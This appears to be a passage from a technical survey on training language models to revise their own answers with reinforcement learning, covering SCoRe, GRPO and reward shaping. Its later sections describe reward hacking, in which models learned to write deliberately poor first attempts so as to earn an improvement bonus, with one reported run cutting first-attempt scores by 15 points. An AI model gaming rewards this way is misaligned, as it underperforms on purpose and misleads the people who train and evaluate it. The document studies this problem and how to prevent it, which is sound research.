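On-policy training corrects distribution shift by having the current model keep generating the first attempts it learns from. When Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe without fresh first attempts, its gain from review fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. But they conclude that on-policy data fixes only distribution shift, and that a model can still collapse when it trains on its own latest mistakes.

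Imitation sometimes works. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 of its own successful revisions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, revision raised the model's accuracy by 1.1 points before this training and by 5.0 points afterwards.

In that test, however, the input indicated whether the model's first attempt was right. A sentence saying that the response was not correct and that the model would start over followed each wrong answer, and an offer to rephrase the answer followed each right one. The training examples had the same sentences. Because they showed when to start over and when to rephrase, this may be why asking the model to rephrase right answers didn't teach it to repeat wrong ones. Pair-SFT had no such signal, and neither does a model in ordinary use.

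### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning trains on new attempts that the model generates as it learns, so it avoids most of the distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues first tried the simplest version, with a reward of 1 if the second attempt was right and 0 otherwise. They applied the updates only to the second attempt, so they expected it to improve more than the first. Instead, accuracy on the training problems rose for both attempts, and the gap between them did not grow.

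They also plotted how often the second attempt gave a different answer from the first. The frequency dropped early in training and stayed low, but this collapse was partial, unlike the complete one after Pair-SFT. The published plot has a scale marked from 20% to 40%, so the model was still changing something like a fifth of its answers.

The first attempt improved even though the reward never applied to it, because the same parameters produce both attempts. A model that learns to write better second solutions has mostly learned to solve the problems better. Tang and colleagues saw the same effect in a run that updated only the second attempt.

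Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse by pointing out that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can answer as well as possible and then repeat itself, or it can answer less well and then improve. Suppose one model gets 60% right at first and never changes anything. Another gets 52% right, fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 3% of its right ones. Its second-attempt accuracy is

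52% + (48% × 0.20) − (52% × 0.03) ≈ 60%.

A reward for final accuracy gives both models the same score, although only one has learned to review. On a training set small enough to memorise, both strategies could reach 100% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where researchers train a model to pick up new tasks from a few examples. If the model can memorise the answer to every training task, it doesn't need the examples and never learns to use them. In self-correction, the first attempt corresponds to those examples.

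Equal scores make collapse possible, and the untrained model's habits make it the usual result. After review, the untrained model had 207 right answers, of which 184 (89%) had been right from the start. Most of the successes that training could reinforce were therefore cases where the model kept a right answer.

A rough calculation shows that the first update favours keeping answers over changing them. If the baseline is the model's average score after review, 0.414, each fix earns a credit of 0.586 and each break a credit of −0.414, so the 23 fixes and 79 breaks add up to about −19. Switching from one wrong answer to another also earns −0.414, which can only lower the total for changing an answer. Credits measured from the average must sum to zero, so the total for keeping an answer is at least 19. The calculation uses one baseline for all 500 problems, whereas training algorithms usually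 set one for each question, so the real totals would differ.

Two effects then reinforce the model's tendency not to revise. As first attempts improve, revision has to fix a larger share of wrong answers to be worthwhile. A model that seldom changes its answers also produces few successful revisions to learn from. In GRPO, second attempts that all repeat the same first answer contribute nothing to the update.

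Two other groups have found similar behaviour in models that take images as input. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, had a model write a first solution, a marker and a second solution within one response. The model learned this format from 10,000 examples in which a stronger model, with access to the reference answer, had written the second solution. They then rewarded only the correctness of the second solution. The first and second solutions were almost equally accurate from the early steps of training to the end, so neither the examples nor the reward had taught the model to correct its answers.

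Accuracies could be identical because fixes and breaks cancel out, but both were rare in a related run that encouraged self-correction through the prompt, with fixes making up less than 1% of samples. Ding and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Adding "Wait" after its answer fixed 0.3% of the problems and broke 0.2%. Adding "Alternatively" fixed none and broke 0.3%. Ding and colleagues describe this as collapse. This result is weaker evidence than their training curves because they don't give the same figures for the model before its training, and because a reasoning model may have checked its work before it answered.

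When Tang and colleagues used GRPO on the chart task and rewarded only the final version of the code, the model repeated its first version in 46.9% of cases. It improved 3.4% of the charts and made 2.6% worse. In nearly half of the cases, the code changed but the score did not, so much of the revision was probably superficial. Repetition rose to 63.0% in another run, in which half of the training examples asked for a single attempt and no review. It was only 16.8% when all the training was on second attempts.

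One explanation is that the model was weak at revision before reinforcement learning began. If the first version of the code already runs, a different version will probably score lower, so the reward favours repetition. *PAG* instead attributes the problem to training that requires a new attempt after every answer without first checking whether one is needed. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that must always write a second attempt, and usually makes the answer worse when it changes something, can protect its score by copying the first.

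Crediting the first attempt with part of the second attempt's reward doesn't prevent collapse by itself. When Kumar and colleagues passed 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first and added a small bonus for improvement, the model still stopped revising. Their two-stage remedy uses a bonus ten times as large.

### Putting a price on each change

A model can stop revising because revision lowers its expected reward, even without memorisation or bad luck in training. The condition under which a review raises accuracy can be extended to show when this happens.

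Suppose the probability that an answer is wrong, as far as the model can tell, is p. A fix earns a bonus and a break costs a penalty, both measured against leaving the answer alone. Revising then has a positive expected reward only if

p × fix rate × bonus > (1 − p) × break rate × penalty.

Solving for p gives the lowest level of doubt at which revision pays:

threshold = (break rate × penalty) / (fix rate × bonus + break rate × penalty).

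For the untrained Gemini model, with a fix rate of 9.7% and a break rate of 30%, the thresholds are as follows.

| Penalty for a break, relative to the bonus for a fix | Revise only if the answer is wrong with probability above |
|---|---|
| Half | 61% |
| Equal | 76% |
| Double | 86% |
| Five times | 94% |
| Ten times | 97% |

Even when the penalty for spoiling a right answer equals the reward for fixing a wrong one, the model should revise an answer only if it is at least 76% likely to be wrong, which corresponds to the earlier break-even accuracy of 24%. Doubling the penalty, perhaps to protect right answers, raises the threshold to 86%. If the model is seldom that sure of an error, the best policy under this reward is never to revise.

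A reward for final accuracy already weights gains and losses equally, because correcting a wrong answer adds one point and spoiling a right one removes one. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change the threshold for revising. So a symmetric improvement bonus, like the one in SCoRe, can strengthen the signal but can't by itself change which revisions are worth making.

The bonus for fixing a wrong answer and the penalty for breaking a right one are not always obvious from a reward's numbers. Ding and colleagues tested a reward that gives 1 for a fix, 0.75 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong and −0.25 for a break. A fix earns 1 more than staying wrong, and a break earns 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1 less than staying right. Because the bonus and penalty are equal, this reward has the same threshold as plain accuracy.

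These thresholds are a derivation from measured rates, not an experimental result, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The estimate p is accurate, so that answers with p = 80% are wrong 80% of the time.
- The fix and break rates are the same at every level of doubt. In reality, a model may revise better when it has found a specific error.
- The measured rates describe what happens when the model revises. They actually describe what happened after a request for review, including the cases where the model kept its answer. If it changed wrong answers more often than right ones, the true threshold is higher than the table shows.
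- The reward doesn't alter the first attempt, and the KL penalty and the cost of extra text don't matter.
- Training finds the policy with the highest expected reward. A policy gradient only moves towards it, through noisy samples.

The chart results fit the basic logic. When the code fails to run, the error message shows that something is wrong, and revising can do little harm. When the code runs, the model has to judge whether the picture is close enough. In the training run that rewarded only the final version, the share of programs that ran rose from 91.8% at the first attempt to 95.2% at the second, while very few working charts improved. The model had learned to revise where doing so raised its reward, and it mostly left working charts unchanged.

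### When never revising is the right policy

A model that cannot detect its errors should leave its answers alone unless its fix rate is high enough for revising every answer to help. Such a model cannot distinguish answers that are more likely to be wrong, so p is its overall error rate. For the untrained Gemini model, that rate was 47.4%, far below the 76% threshold, so it would have done better never to revise.

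The model fixed 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones. A reward could still make it revise every answer, but only if the penalty for spoiling a right answer were less than 29% of the reward for fixing a wrong one. A model that followed this incentive would get more reward than one that never revised, but it would also get more answers wrong.

A model that can detect some of its errors may still not gain from revising. In the earlier measurements on MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 28% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, with a first-attempt accuracy of 75.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 68 wrong ones and 53 right ones, so a rejected answer is wrong only 56% of the time. With Gemini's fix and break rates, this model should keep even the answers it rejects. To pass the threshold when fixes and breaks are weighted equally, it would need to judge its answers more accurately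 or find better replacements.

If the model could detect its wrong answers perfectly, it would never change a right one, so the size of the penalty wouldn't matter. At Gemini's fix rate, it would gain 4.6 points, from 52.6% to 57.2%. A model that never revises therefore gives up at most 4.6 points at this fix rate, much less than the 11.2 points the untrained model lost by revising badly.

Never revising may be the best strategy for a model early in training, given its skills at that point. But a model that stops revising then gets almost no practice at judging its answers or correcting them, so it has little chance to improve at either.

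## Paying for improvement between attempts

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) adds a preliminary stage and a bonus to a plain reward for right answers. The preliminary stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first from changing, and the bonus, applied in the main stage, rewards improvement from the first attempt to the second. Kumar and colleagues added both to prevent the collapse they had seen when they rewarded only the final answer. They describe the result as the first significantly positive gain from having a model review its own answers without feedback.

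### Stage I: holding the first attempt still

In this stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training maximises

average second-attempt reward − β₂ × KL(current first attempts ‖ starting model's first attempts).

Kumar and colleagues set β₂, the weight of the KL penalty on first attempts, to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. The mathematics value is ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty, 0.01, which applies throughout training. If the model's first attempts typically became 2.7 times as probable as they were under the starting model, the divergence would be 1 and a β₂ of 0.1 would give a penalty of 0.1. This would cancel the reward from getting ten more second attempts right in every hundred.

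Stage I limits what the model can gain by improving its first attempt and repeating it. Copying every first answer would still raise the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy after review from 41.4% to 52.6%, because it would no longer change right answers to wrong ones. To score higher while its first attempts stay the same, the model has to correct wrong answers. In the published training curves, Stage I produced a much wider gap between the two attempts than plain reinforcement learning did, and the model kept changing its answers.

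This stage may not teach the model to find errors, because a second attempt that ignored the first and solved the problem better would earn the same reward.

### Stage II: the improvement bonus

Stage II starts from the resulting model and trains both attempts. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the scores from the answer checker, the first attempt earns r₁ and the second earns

r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁).

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, and used 10 for both mathematics and programming.

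| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −α | −10 |

The bonus was intended to emphasise changes in correctness between attempts, rewarding the model for turning a wrong answer into a right one and penalising it heavily for the reverse.

How credit is assigned matters as much as the reward values. Training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in the first attempt according to r₁ alone, and applies the reward in the table only to the tokens in the second attempt. The model therefore gets no credit for making a mistake in the first attempt that it can later fix. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* likewise describes SCoRe as computing the reward independently at each turn.

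In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had the model revise stored first attempts from the starting model along with its own new first attempts. They found this especially useful in Stage II when training data was limited.

### What training changed

For mathematics, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH training set plus 4,500 problems from its test set, and kept the other 500 for testing. For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. The table also includes Self-Refine prompting of the untrained models. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

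| Test and method | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed, of all problems | Broken, of all problems | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
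| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 32.1 | 5.8 |

On MATH, training mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone during review. Review lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. This comparison slightly understates the progress in fixing, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to fix. If its first-attempt accuracy had stayed at 52.6%, its new fix and break rates would have given about 2.3 points from more fixes and 14.6 from fewer breaks.

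Self-Refine prompting avoided much of that damage without training, with the untrained Gemini turning right answers wrong on only 4.2% of the problems. Compared with Self-Refine, SCoRe improves the change in accuracy between attempts by 5.4 points, of which 2.8 come from spoiling fewer right answers and 2.6 from fixing more wrong ones. The headline figure of 15.6 points therefore depends heavily on how badly the untrained model responded to one particular prompt.

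The programming results look different. The gain from review rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, or from 5 programs to 20. Of the 15 extra programs, 12 came from more fixes and 3 from fewer breaks. Fewer breaks contributed little partly because the untrained model had broken only 8 programs.

HumanEval may also make errors easier to notice, because its problem descriptions often include sample inputs and outputs. In one published example, the model had to count the even and odd digits of an integer. Its first program failed on negative numbers because it tried to read the minus sign as a digit. Its second program took the absolute value first. The description gave the correct result for −12, so the model had a result to check its program against, although it couldn't run the code.

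SCoRe repaired 60.6% of PaLM 2's faulty programs, barely more than Pair-SFT's 59.8%. But when the models corrected their own HumanEval programs, SCoRe fixed 15.2% of the problems and Pair-SFT only 4.3%.

The new rates also change when a review is worth requesting. On MATH, the break-even accuracy rose from 24% to

14.5 / (14.5 + 2.3) ≈ 86%.

On HumanEval it rose from 65% to 85%. If the rates stayed the same on other problems, the trained model would gain from reviewing any set of mathematics problems on which it started below 86%. The rates would probably vary at least a little, but the results by difficulty are encouraging. SCoRe broke no right answers on the easiest two of MATH's five levels, where a model has the most right answers to lose. The three harder levels showed similar net gains.

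Kumar and colleagues trained the model on two attempts. When they asked it for up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

The researchers also tested whether revision is a good use of extra computing. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a model trained with SCoRe could either sample 32 answers and take a majority vote, or sample 16, revise each one, and vote on the revisions. Voting alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and voting after revision raised it by 10.5. In models without SCoRe training, voting had clearly beaten revision.

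### How much each part contributes

Kumar and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment with parts of the method removed or replaced. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the change between attempts in percentage points.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
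| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Without fresh first attempts | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

Removing the bonus lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, and removing Stage I lowers it by 2.2 points, or eleven problems. Kumar and colleagues report one result for each variant, without repeated training runs or confidence intervals.

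Full SCoRe fixed 29 problems and broke 7, a net gain of 22. If the test problems are a random sample, the standard error of that gain is roughly six problems, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But a difference of nine between two runs, each with an error of that size, could easily be due to chance, and differences between training runs would add further uncertainty. The evidence that the bonus helps is therefore suggestive at best, as is the evidence for Stage I.

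Both of these reduced versions still gained more than two points from review, so neither part is essential. The table has no run that removes both parts. The closest is the plain reinforcement learning run that collapsed, for which Kumar and colleagues published training curves but not test accuracy.

The last row is a more demanding baseline than the untrained model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, with no practice at revising, reduced the accuracy lost in review from 11.2 points to 2.4. It also brought first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%. Without review, that model would be only 2.6 points, or 13 problems, below SCoRe's final accuracy, and it would generate only one answer per problem.

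Experiments with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, show the effect of each stage in a three-attempt version. Kumar and colleagues first trained the second attempt while holding the first in place, then trained the third while holding the first two. In Stage II, they trained all three, with a bonus for improvement over the previous attempt. These are the MATH accuracies in per cent.

| Gemma 2 2B | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
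|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| After training the second attempt | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| After training the third attempt | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| After Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Just before Stage II, accuracy rose by 6.6 points between the first and third attempts, compared with 1.0 point afterwards. Stage II made the first attempt almost as accurate as the third had been before. Users benefit from better first attempts, but the bonus did not prevent a pattern that resembles the start of a collapse, in which first attempts improve and revision has little left to add.

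The gap between attempts held up better on two related tests. From the first attempt to the third, the finished model's score rose from 23.4% to 25.6% on Functional MATH, which consists of variants of MATH problems, and from 3.9% to 5.7% on the harder MathOdyssey.

Kumar and colleagues could not release their trained Gemini models, but other researchers have since implemented the method on open models. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, compared their own training method with it on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B.

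### What the bonus does to the updates

With α = 10, a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether or not the first attempt was right. It earns 11 rather than 0 after a wrong first attempt, and 1 rather than −10 after a right one. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns more than keeping a right one, but the model never chooses between the two, because its first attempt is already right or wrong by the time it writes the second.

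The same result follows from the formula for the policy gradient. For a question x, a first attempt y₁ and a second attempt y₂, the average update from the second attempt is the average of

[(1 + α) × r₂ − α × r₁] × ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁).

For a given first attempt, α × r₁ is a constant. Multiplying ∇ log π by a constant and averaging over all possible second attempts gives zero:

Σ π(y₂ | x, y₁) × ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) = Σ ∇ π(y₂ | x, y₁) = ∇ 1 = 0.

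The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible second attempts always add up to 1. The term −α × r₁ therefore acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. What remains is

(1 + α) × average of [r₂ × ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁)].

So on average, SCoRe's bonus has the same effect as a reward of 11 for a right second attempt and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the first attempt was. Fixing a wrong answer gains as much reward as spoiling a right one loses, so revising becomes worthwhile at the same level of doubt as under a plain reward for accuracy.

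Training can't use the difference in reward to choose between two strategies: answering well at once and then repeating the answer, or making a mistake first and then fixing it. The second attempt gets 1 point for repeating a right answer and 11 for fixing a wrong one, but the strategies differ in their first attempts, and the bonus doesn't apply to those. This conclusion is derived from the published reward, and Kumar and colleagues don't report it. They argue that the bonus should keep training away from the strategy of answering well and then repeating the answer.

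If the bonus did add 1.8 points, it must have done so through something other than the reward for a fix or the penalty for a break. It may have changed the balance between the two attempts. The same parameters produce both, and training gives their rewards equal weight without the bonus. With it, the second attempt counts eleven times as much. Kumar and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying every reward by 11 would therefore change little, but multiplying only the second attempt's reward shifts the updates towards better second attempts.

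Some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. In one of the runs that collapsed, Kumar and colleagues trained only the second attempt, which gave it all the weight, but the gap between attempts did not grow. Extra weight might still help after Stage I, when the model already revises more productively.

The bonus also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward for the second attempt. With a penalty of β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

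e^(reward / β).

At β = 0.01, a plain reward already favours a right answer over a wrong one by a factor of e^100, and the bonus raises this to e^1100. Either factor would make a right answer almost certain on any training problem where the starting model had a realistic chance of producing one. The penalty therefore hardly constrains the ideal policy, though it could affect how quickly training approaches that policy.

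Noise is a more promising explanation. The cancellation holds on average, but each update uses a limited number of samples, and the bonus changes the credit each sample gets. Suppose half of the model's first attempts at a question are right, and on review it keeps 70% of the right answers and fixes 10% of the wrong ones. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward for the whole question, each second attempt gets the credit shown in the table below. The bonus column is divided by 11 to put it on the same scale. The last column shows the credit under a plain reward if the algorithm instead subtracted separate averages for right and wrong first attempts.

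| Outcome | Plain reward | With the bonus | Plain reward, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | +0.60 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
| Fixed | +0.60 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| Stays wrong | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Broken | −0.40 | −0.85 | −0.70 |

In every column, a right second attempt gets a reward exactly 1 higher than a wrong one after the same first attempt, so the average updates are identical. But a plain reward with one average for the question gives a fix no more credit than an unchanged right answer. Most of that credit reflects how good the first attempt was, which the second attempt could not affect. The bonus removes much of this effect, bringing the credits closer to those in the last column. In a small batch, the rare fixes and breaks then stand out more from the many second attempts that changed nothing.

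That benefit disappears if the algorithm already compares second attempts that follow the same first attempt, or if the first attempts at a question are all correct or all wrong. With GRPO, the bonus can have no effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If every answer in the group follows the same correct first attempt, rewards of 1 and −10 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

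An experiment in *PAG* also suggests that the effect of a bonus can depend on details of the algorithm that seem unrelated to it. In PAG, the model judges its first solution before deciding whether to write a second. On MATH500, reward shaping intended to improve the second solution didn't help Qwen2.5-1.5B by itself, but it helped moderately when the researchers also normalised the advantages of judgements and solutions separately. They suggest that normalising them together had diluted the effect of the shaping.

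The extra weight on second attempts might also help by strengthening useful revisions early in Stage II, so that the model keeps revising as its first attempts improve. The published ablations do not include a direct test of all these explanations, which would replace the bonus with a flat reward of 11 for a right second attempt. If the results matched SCoRe's, the comparison with the first attempt would be unnecessary. If they were worse, the comparison would probably be helping by reducing noise.

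### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping long predates language models, and so does the problem of shaping rewards that teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), recount an example from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

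Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Their theorem assigns each state of the task a number Φ, called its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward must be

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With this extra reward, the best policies are exactly the same as without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless one makes further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy.

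The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when γ = 1. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards form a sum in which each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only two terms survive:

total extra reward = Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The policy doesn't control the starting state, so if the final state always has potential zero, the total shaping reward is the same for every policy and can't favour one over another. A bicycle that rides in a circle returns to the same potential, so it earns no net shaping reward from the lap.

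SCoRe's bonus looks like an example of this. Let the potential be zero for the bare question and α times the correctness of the latest attempt after that. The second attempt then moves the potential from α × r₁ to α × r₂, and with γ = 1 the difference is exactly the bonus. But the bonus fails three of the theorem's conditions:

- The final potential has to be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that tasks of finite length require this for every end state. SCoRe's final potential is α whenever the second attempt is right.
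- Every step has to carry its extra reward. Moving from the question to the first attempt should pay α × r₁, but SCoRe adds nothing there.
- The extra reward and the training objective have to use the same discount factor, an assumption that *Length Value Model* (2026) states explicitly. SCoRe's bonus is an undiscounted difference, as if γ were 1, but it credits each attempt only with its immediate reward, which corresponds to γ = 0.

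The theorem therefore doesn't cover SCoRe. This doesn't mean the bonus is harmful, because the converse is only about tasks in general. SCoRe has a different guarantee because it never credits the first attempt with the second attempt's reward. This makes −α × r₁ a baseline, so the best second attempt is the same with or without the bonus. The guarantee would be lost if training credited the first attempt with the sum of both rewards.

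*ProCredit* (2026), a method for training models on tasks with many steps, also gives the final state a non-zero potential, and does so on purpose. Each step receives a reward proportional to the change in progress, so undoing progress cancels the reward for making it. Because every step's reward is counted, the total depends only on the progress at the start and at the end. A successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one, and the best policies on solvable tasks remain the same.

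Adding the missing payment for the first attempt would give SCoRe the same property. The total extra reward would be

α × r₁ + α × (r₂ − r₁) = α × r₂,

which depends only on the final answer and pays nothing for a detour through a mistake.

Such a reward would be safe, but it would not do what Kumar and colleagues wanted from the bonus. Their difficulty was that revising and answering correctly at once were equally good policies on the training problems. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it leaves the best policies unchanged, so it would preserve that tie. To favour revision, a reward would have to influence the first attempt, and it could do that only by making an immediately correct answer worth less.

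## Rewards that pay for a wrong first attempt

If a model gets more reward for fixing a wrong answer than for being right the first time, it can learn to get its first attempt wrong. SCoRe avoids this by crediting the first attempt only with its own score. If training also credits the first attempt with later rewards, a wrong answer that the model then fixes can earn the most reward.

### When an error becomes profitable

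In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards as well as its own, because it may have helped to bring them about. The total, with later rewards multiplied by the discount factor γ, is the action's return. Under SCoRe's rewards, the first attempt earns r₁ and the second earns r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁). The first attempt's return is then

r₁ + γ × [r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γ × α) × r₁ + γ × (1 + α) × r₂.

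When γ × α exceeds 1, the factor in front of r₁ is negative, so a right first attempt lowers the return if the second attempt stays the same. The table shows the return from the first attempt in each of the four outcomes.

| Discount and bonus | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then wrong | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, α = 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| γ = 1, α = 10 | 2 | 11 | 0 | −9 |
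| γ = 0.8, α = 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| γ = 0, any α | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a model that is right twice earns 1 for each attempt and no bonus, a total of 2. A model that is wrong first and then right earns 0 for the first attempt, 1 for the second and a bonus of 2, a total of 3.

The error only pays if the model can repair it. Take a question that the model could answer correctly at once. Suppose it would keep that right answer on review with probability k, and would fix a wrong one with probability f. Erring first has the higher expected return if

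f > k − (γ × α − 1) / (γ × (1 + α)).

If γ = 1 and a model keeps 98% of its right answers, f has to exceed about 65% when α = 2, but only about 16% when α = 10. Models rarely fix their real errors that often. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, fixed 14.5% of its errors after SCoRe training. But an error the model could have avoided is probably much easier to fix, because the model can already produce the right answer.

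A model sometimes gets a question wrong and then fixes it. If the large reward for the fix is also credited to the first attempt, the update makes similar wrong first attempts more likely. Researchers describe such errors as deliberate, but they can arise this way without any intention on the model's part.

One SCoRe experiment used γ = 0.8 and α = 1, and the model stopped revising instead of learning to get its first answer wrong. This result isn't evidence against the exploit, because γ × α was only 0.8, so being right twice still earned more than a repair (third row of the table). Erring first would have earned more reward only if the model's rate of fixing wrong answers was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than its rate of keeping right ones. With γ at 0.8, α would have to exceed 1.25 for a repair to earn more than being right twice.

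Many GRPO systems give both attempts one shared score instead of computing separate returns. This makes the exploit easier to test for, because it exists if fixing a wrong answer scores higher than keeping a right one. Ding and colleagues' reward gives 1 for a fix and 0.75 for staying right, so it has this exploit if both attempts share the score.

### Models that learned to err first

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) proposes CoCoS, a training method for code models with about a billion parameters. It warns that rewarding only the difference r₂ − r₁ may lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task better. When the researchers trained a model with that reward, training often widened the difference by lowering the first score. Two right answers earn 0 under this rule, the same as two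 wrong ones, so a right first attempt can never increase the reward.

The clearest measurements come from the chart experiments of Tang and colleagues, who used GRPO with one reward shared by both attempts. In one run, they added a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second attempt scored higher than the first on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, they also added half of the first attempt's score. The table gives average scores out of 100 and the other figures in per cent.

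| Reward shared by both attempts | First attempt | Second attempt | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| Final score and bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Final score, bonus and half of first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 55.6 |

The bonus alone cut the first attempt's score by 15 points, and the share of first programs that ran at all fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model was intentionally writing extremely poor first versions. The second version still scored about the same as it had without the bonus.

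The reward ignored the first chart's quality and gave the same bonus for any improvement. A slightly worse first chart would have been enough to earn it, but the model lost nothing by making the chart very bad, and a very bad chart is easy to improve. The model also saw the rendered chart or an error message before revising, which made repair easier than in review without feedback. Each row describes a single training run, but a drop of 15 points is too large to dismiss as the usual variation between runs.

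Abbasloo and Cheng also report seeing the exploit in their own code. The report is in an appendix on controls against reward hacking, which gives no figures for the affected run. In their method, a model argues against its own first answer, rules on that argument and then settles on a final answer. Training gives the first and final answers one shared return.

The published reward gives a model no advantage for getting its first answer wrong. It gives 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. The points for the final answer double if both the first answer and the answer in the opposing argument were wrong. A model that is right throughout therefore gets 2.4, and one that errs first gets at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. Without the point for the first answer, a model that is right throughout would get only 1.4, while one that errs first could still get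 2.4.

Abbasloo and Cheng describe three controls:

- They compared first-answer accuracy at the same points in training, and it did not fall. They call this a control and not a result, because first answers improved in every version they trained, including one that did not reward the exchange.
- They measured how often the final answer merely copied the opposing argument's answer. This fell from 69.3% without rewards for the exchange to about 39–42% in the versions that rewarded the ruling. When they removed only the reward for the ruling, it was 70.5%.
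- They checked whether the model was gaining reward through malformed output. Format failures stayed below 2% of answers, except for first attempts in their SCoRe runs on Gemma-2 9B, where they were around 5%.

Only the first of these directly concerns deliberate errors. They point out that a model that rejected every challenge, even valid ones, would pass all three, so they penalise and measure that failure separately.

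### Crediting each attempt with its own score

SCoRe sets γ to zero, and Abbasloo and Cheng did the same when they implemented it on open models. With γ at zero, no value of α can let the model gain reward by getting its first attempt wrong.

The drawback is that the first attempt gets no credit for helping the second. A wrong first attempt that shows every step may be easier to check than one that jumps to the answer, but both get the same reward.

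### Giving the first attempt some weight

CoCoS keeps a shared reward but adds back part of the first attempt's score. For two attempts, *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* defines it as

(r₂ − r₁) + γ × r₁ = r₂ − (1 − γ) × r₁.

Here γ sets how much of the first attempt's score remains after the subtraction, rather than discounting later rewards as it usually does. The researchers set it to 0.5. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model earns 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.5 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Fixing an error therefore still earns twice as much as keeping a right answer.

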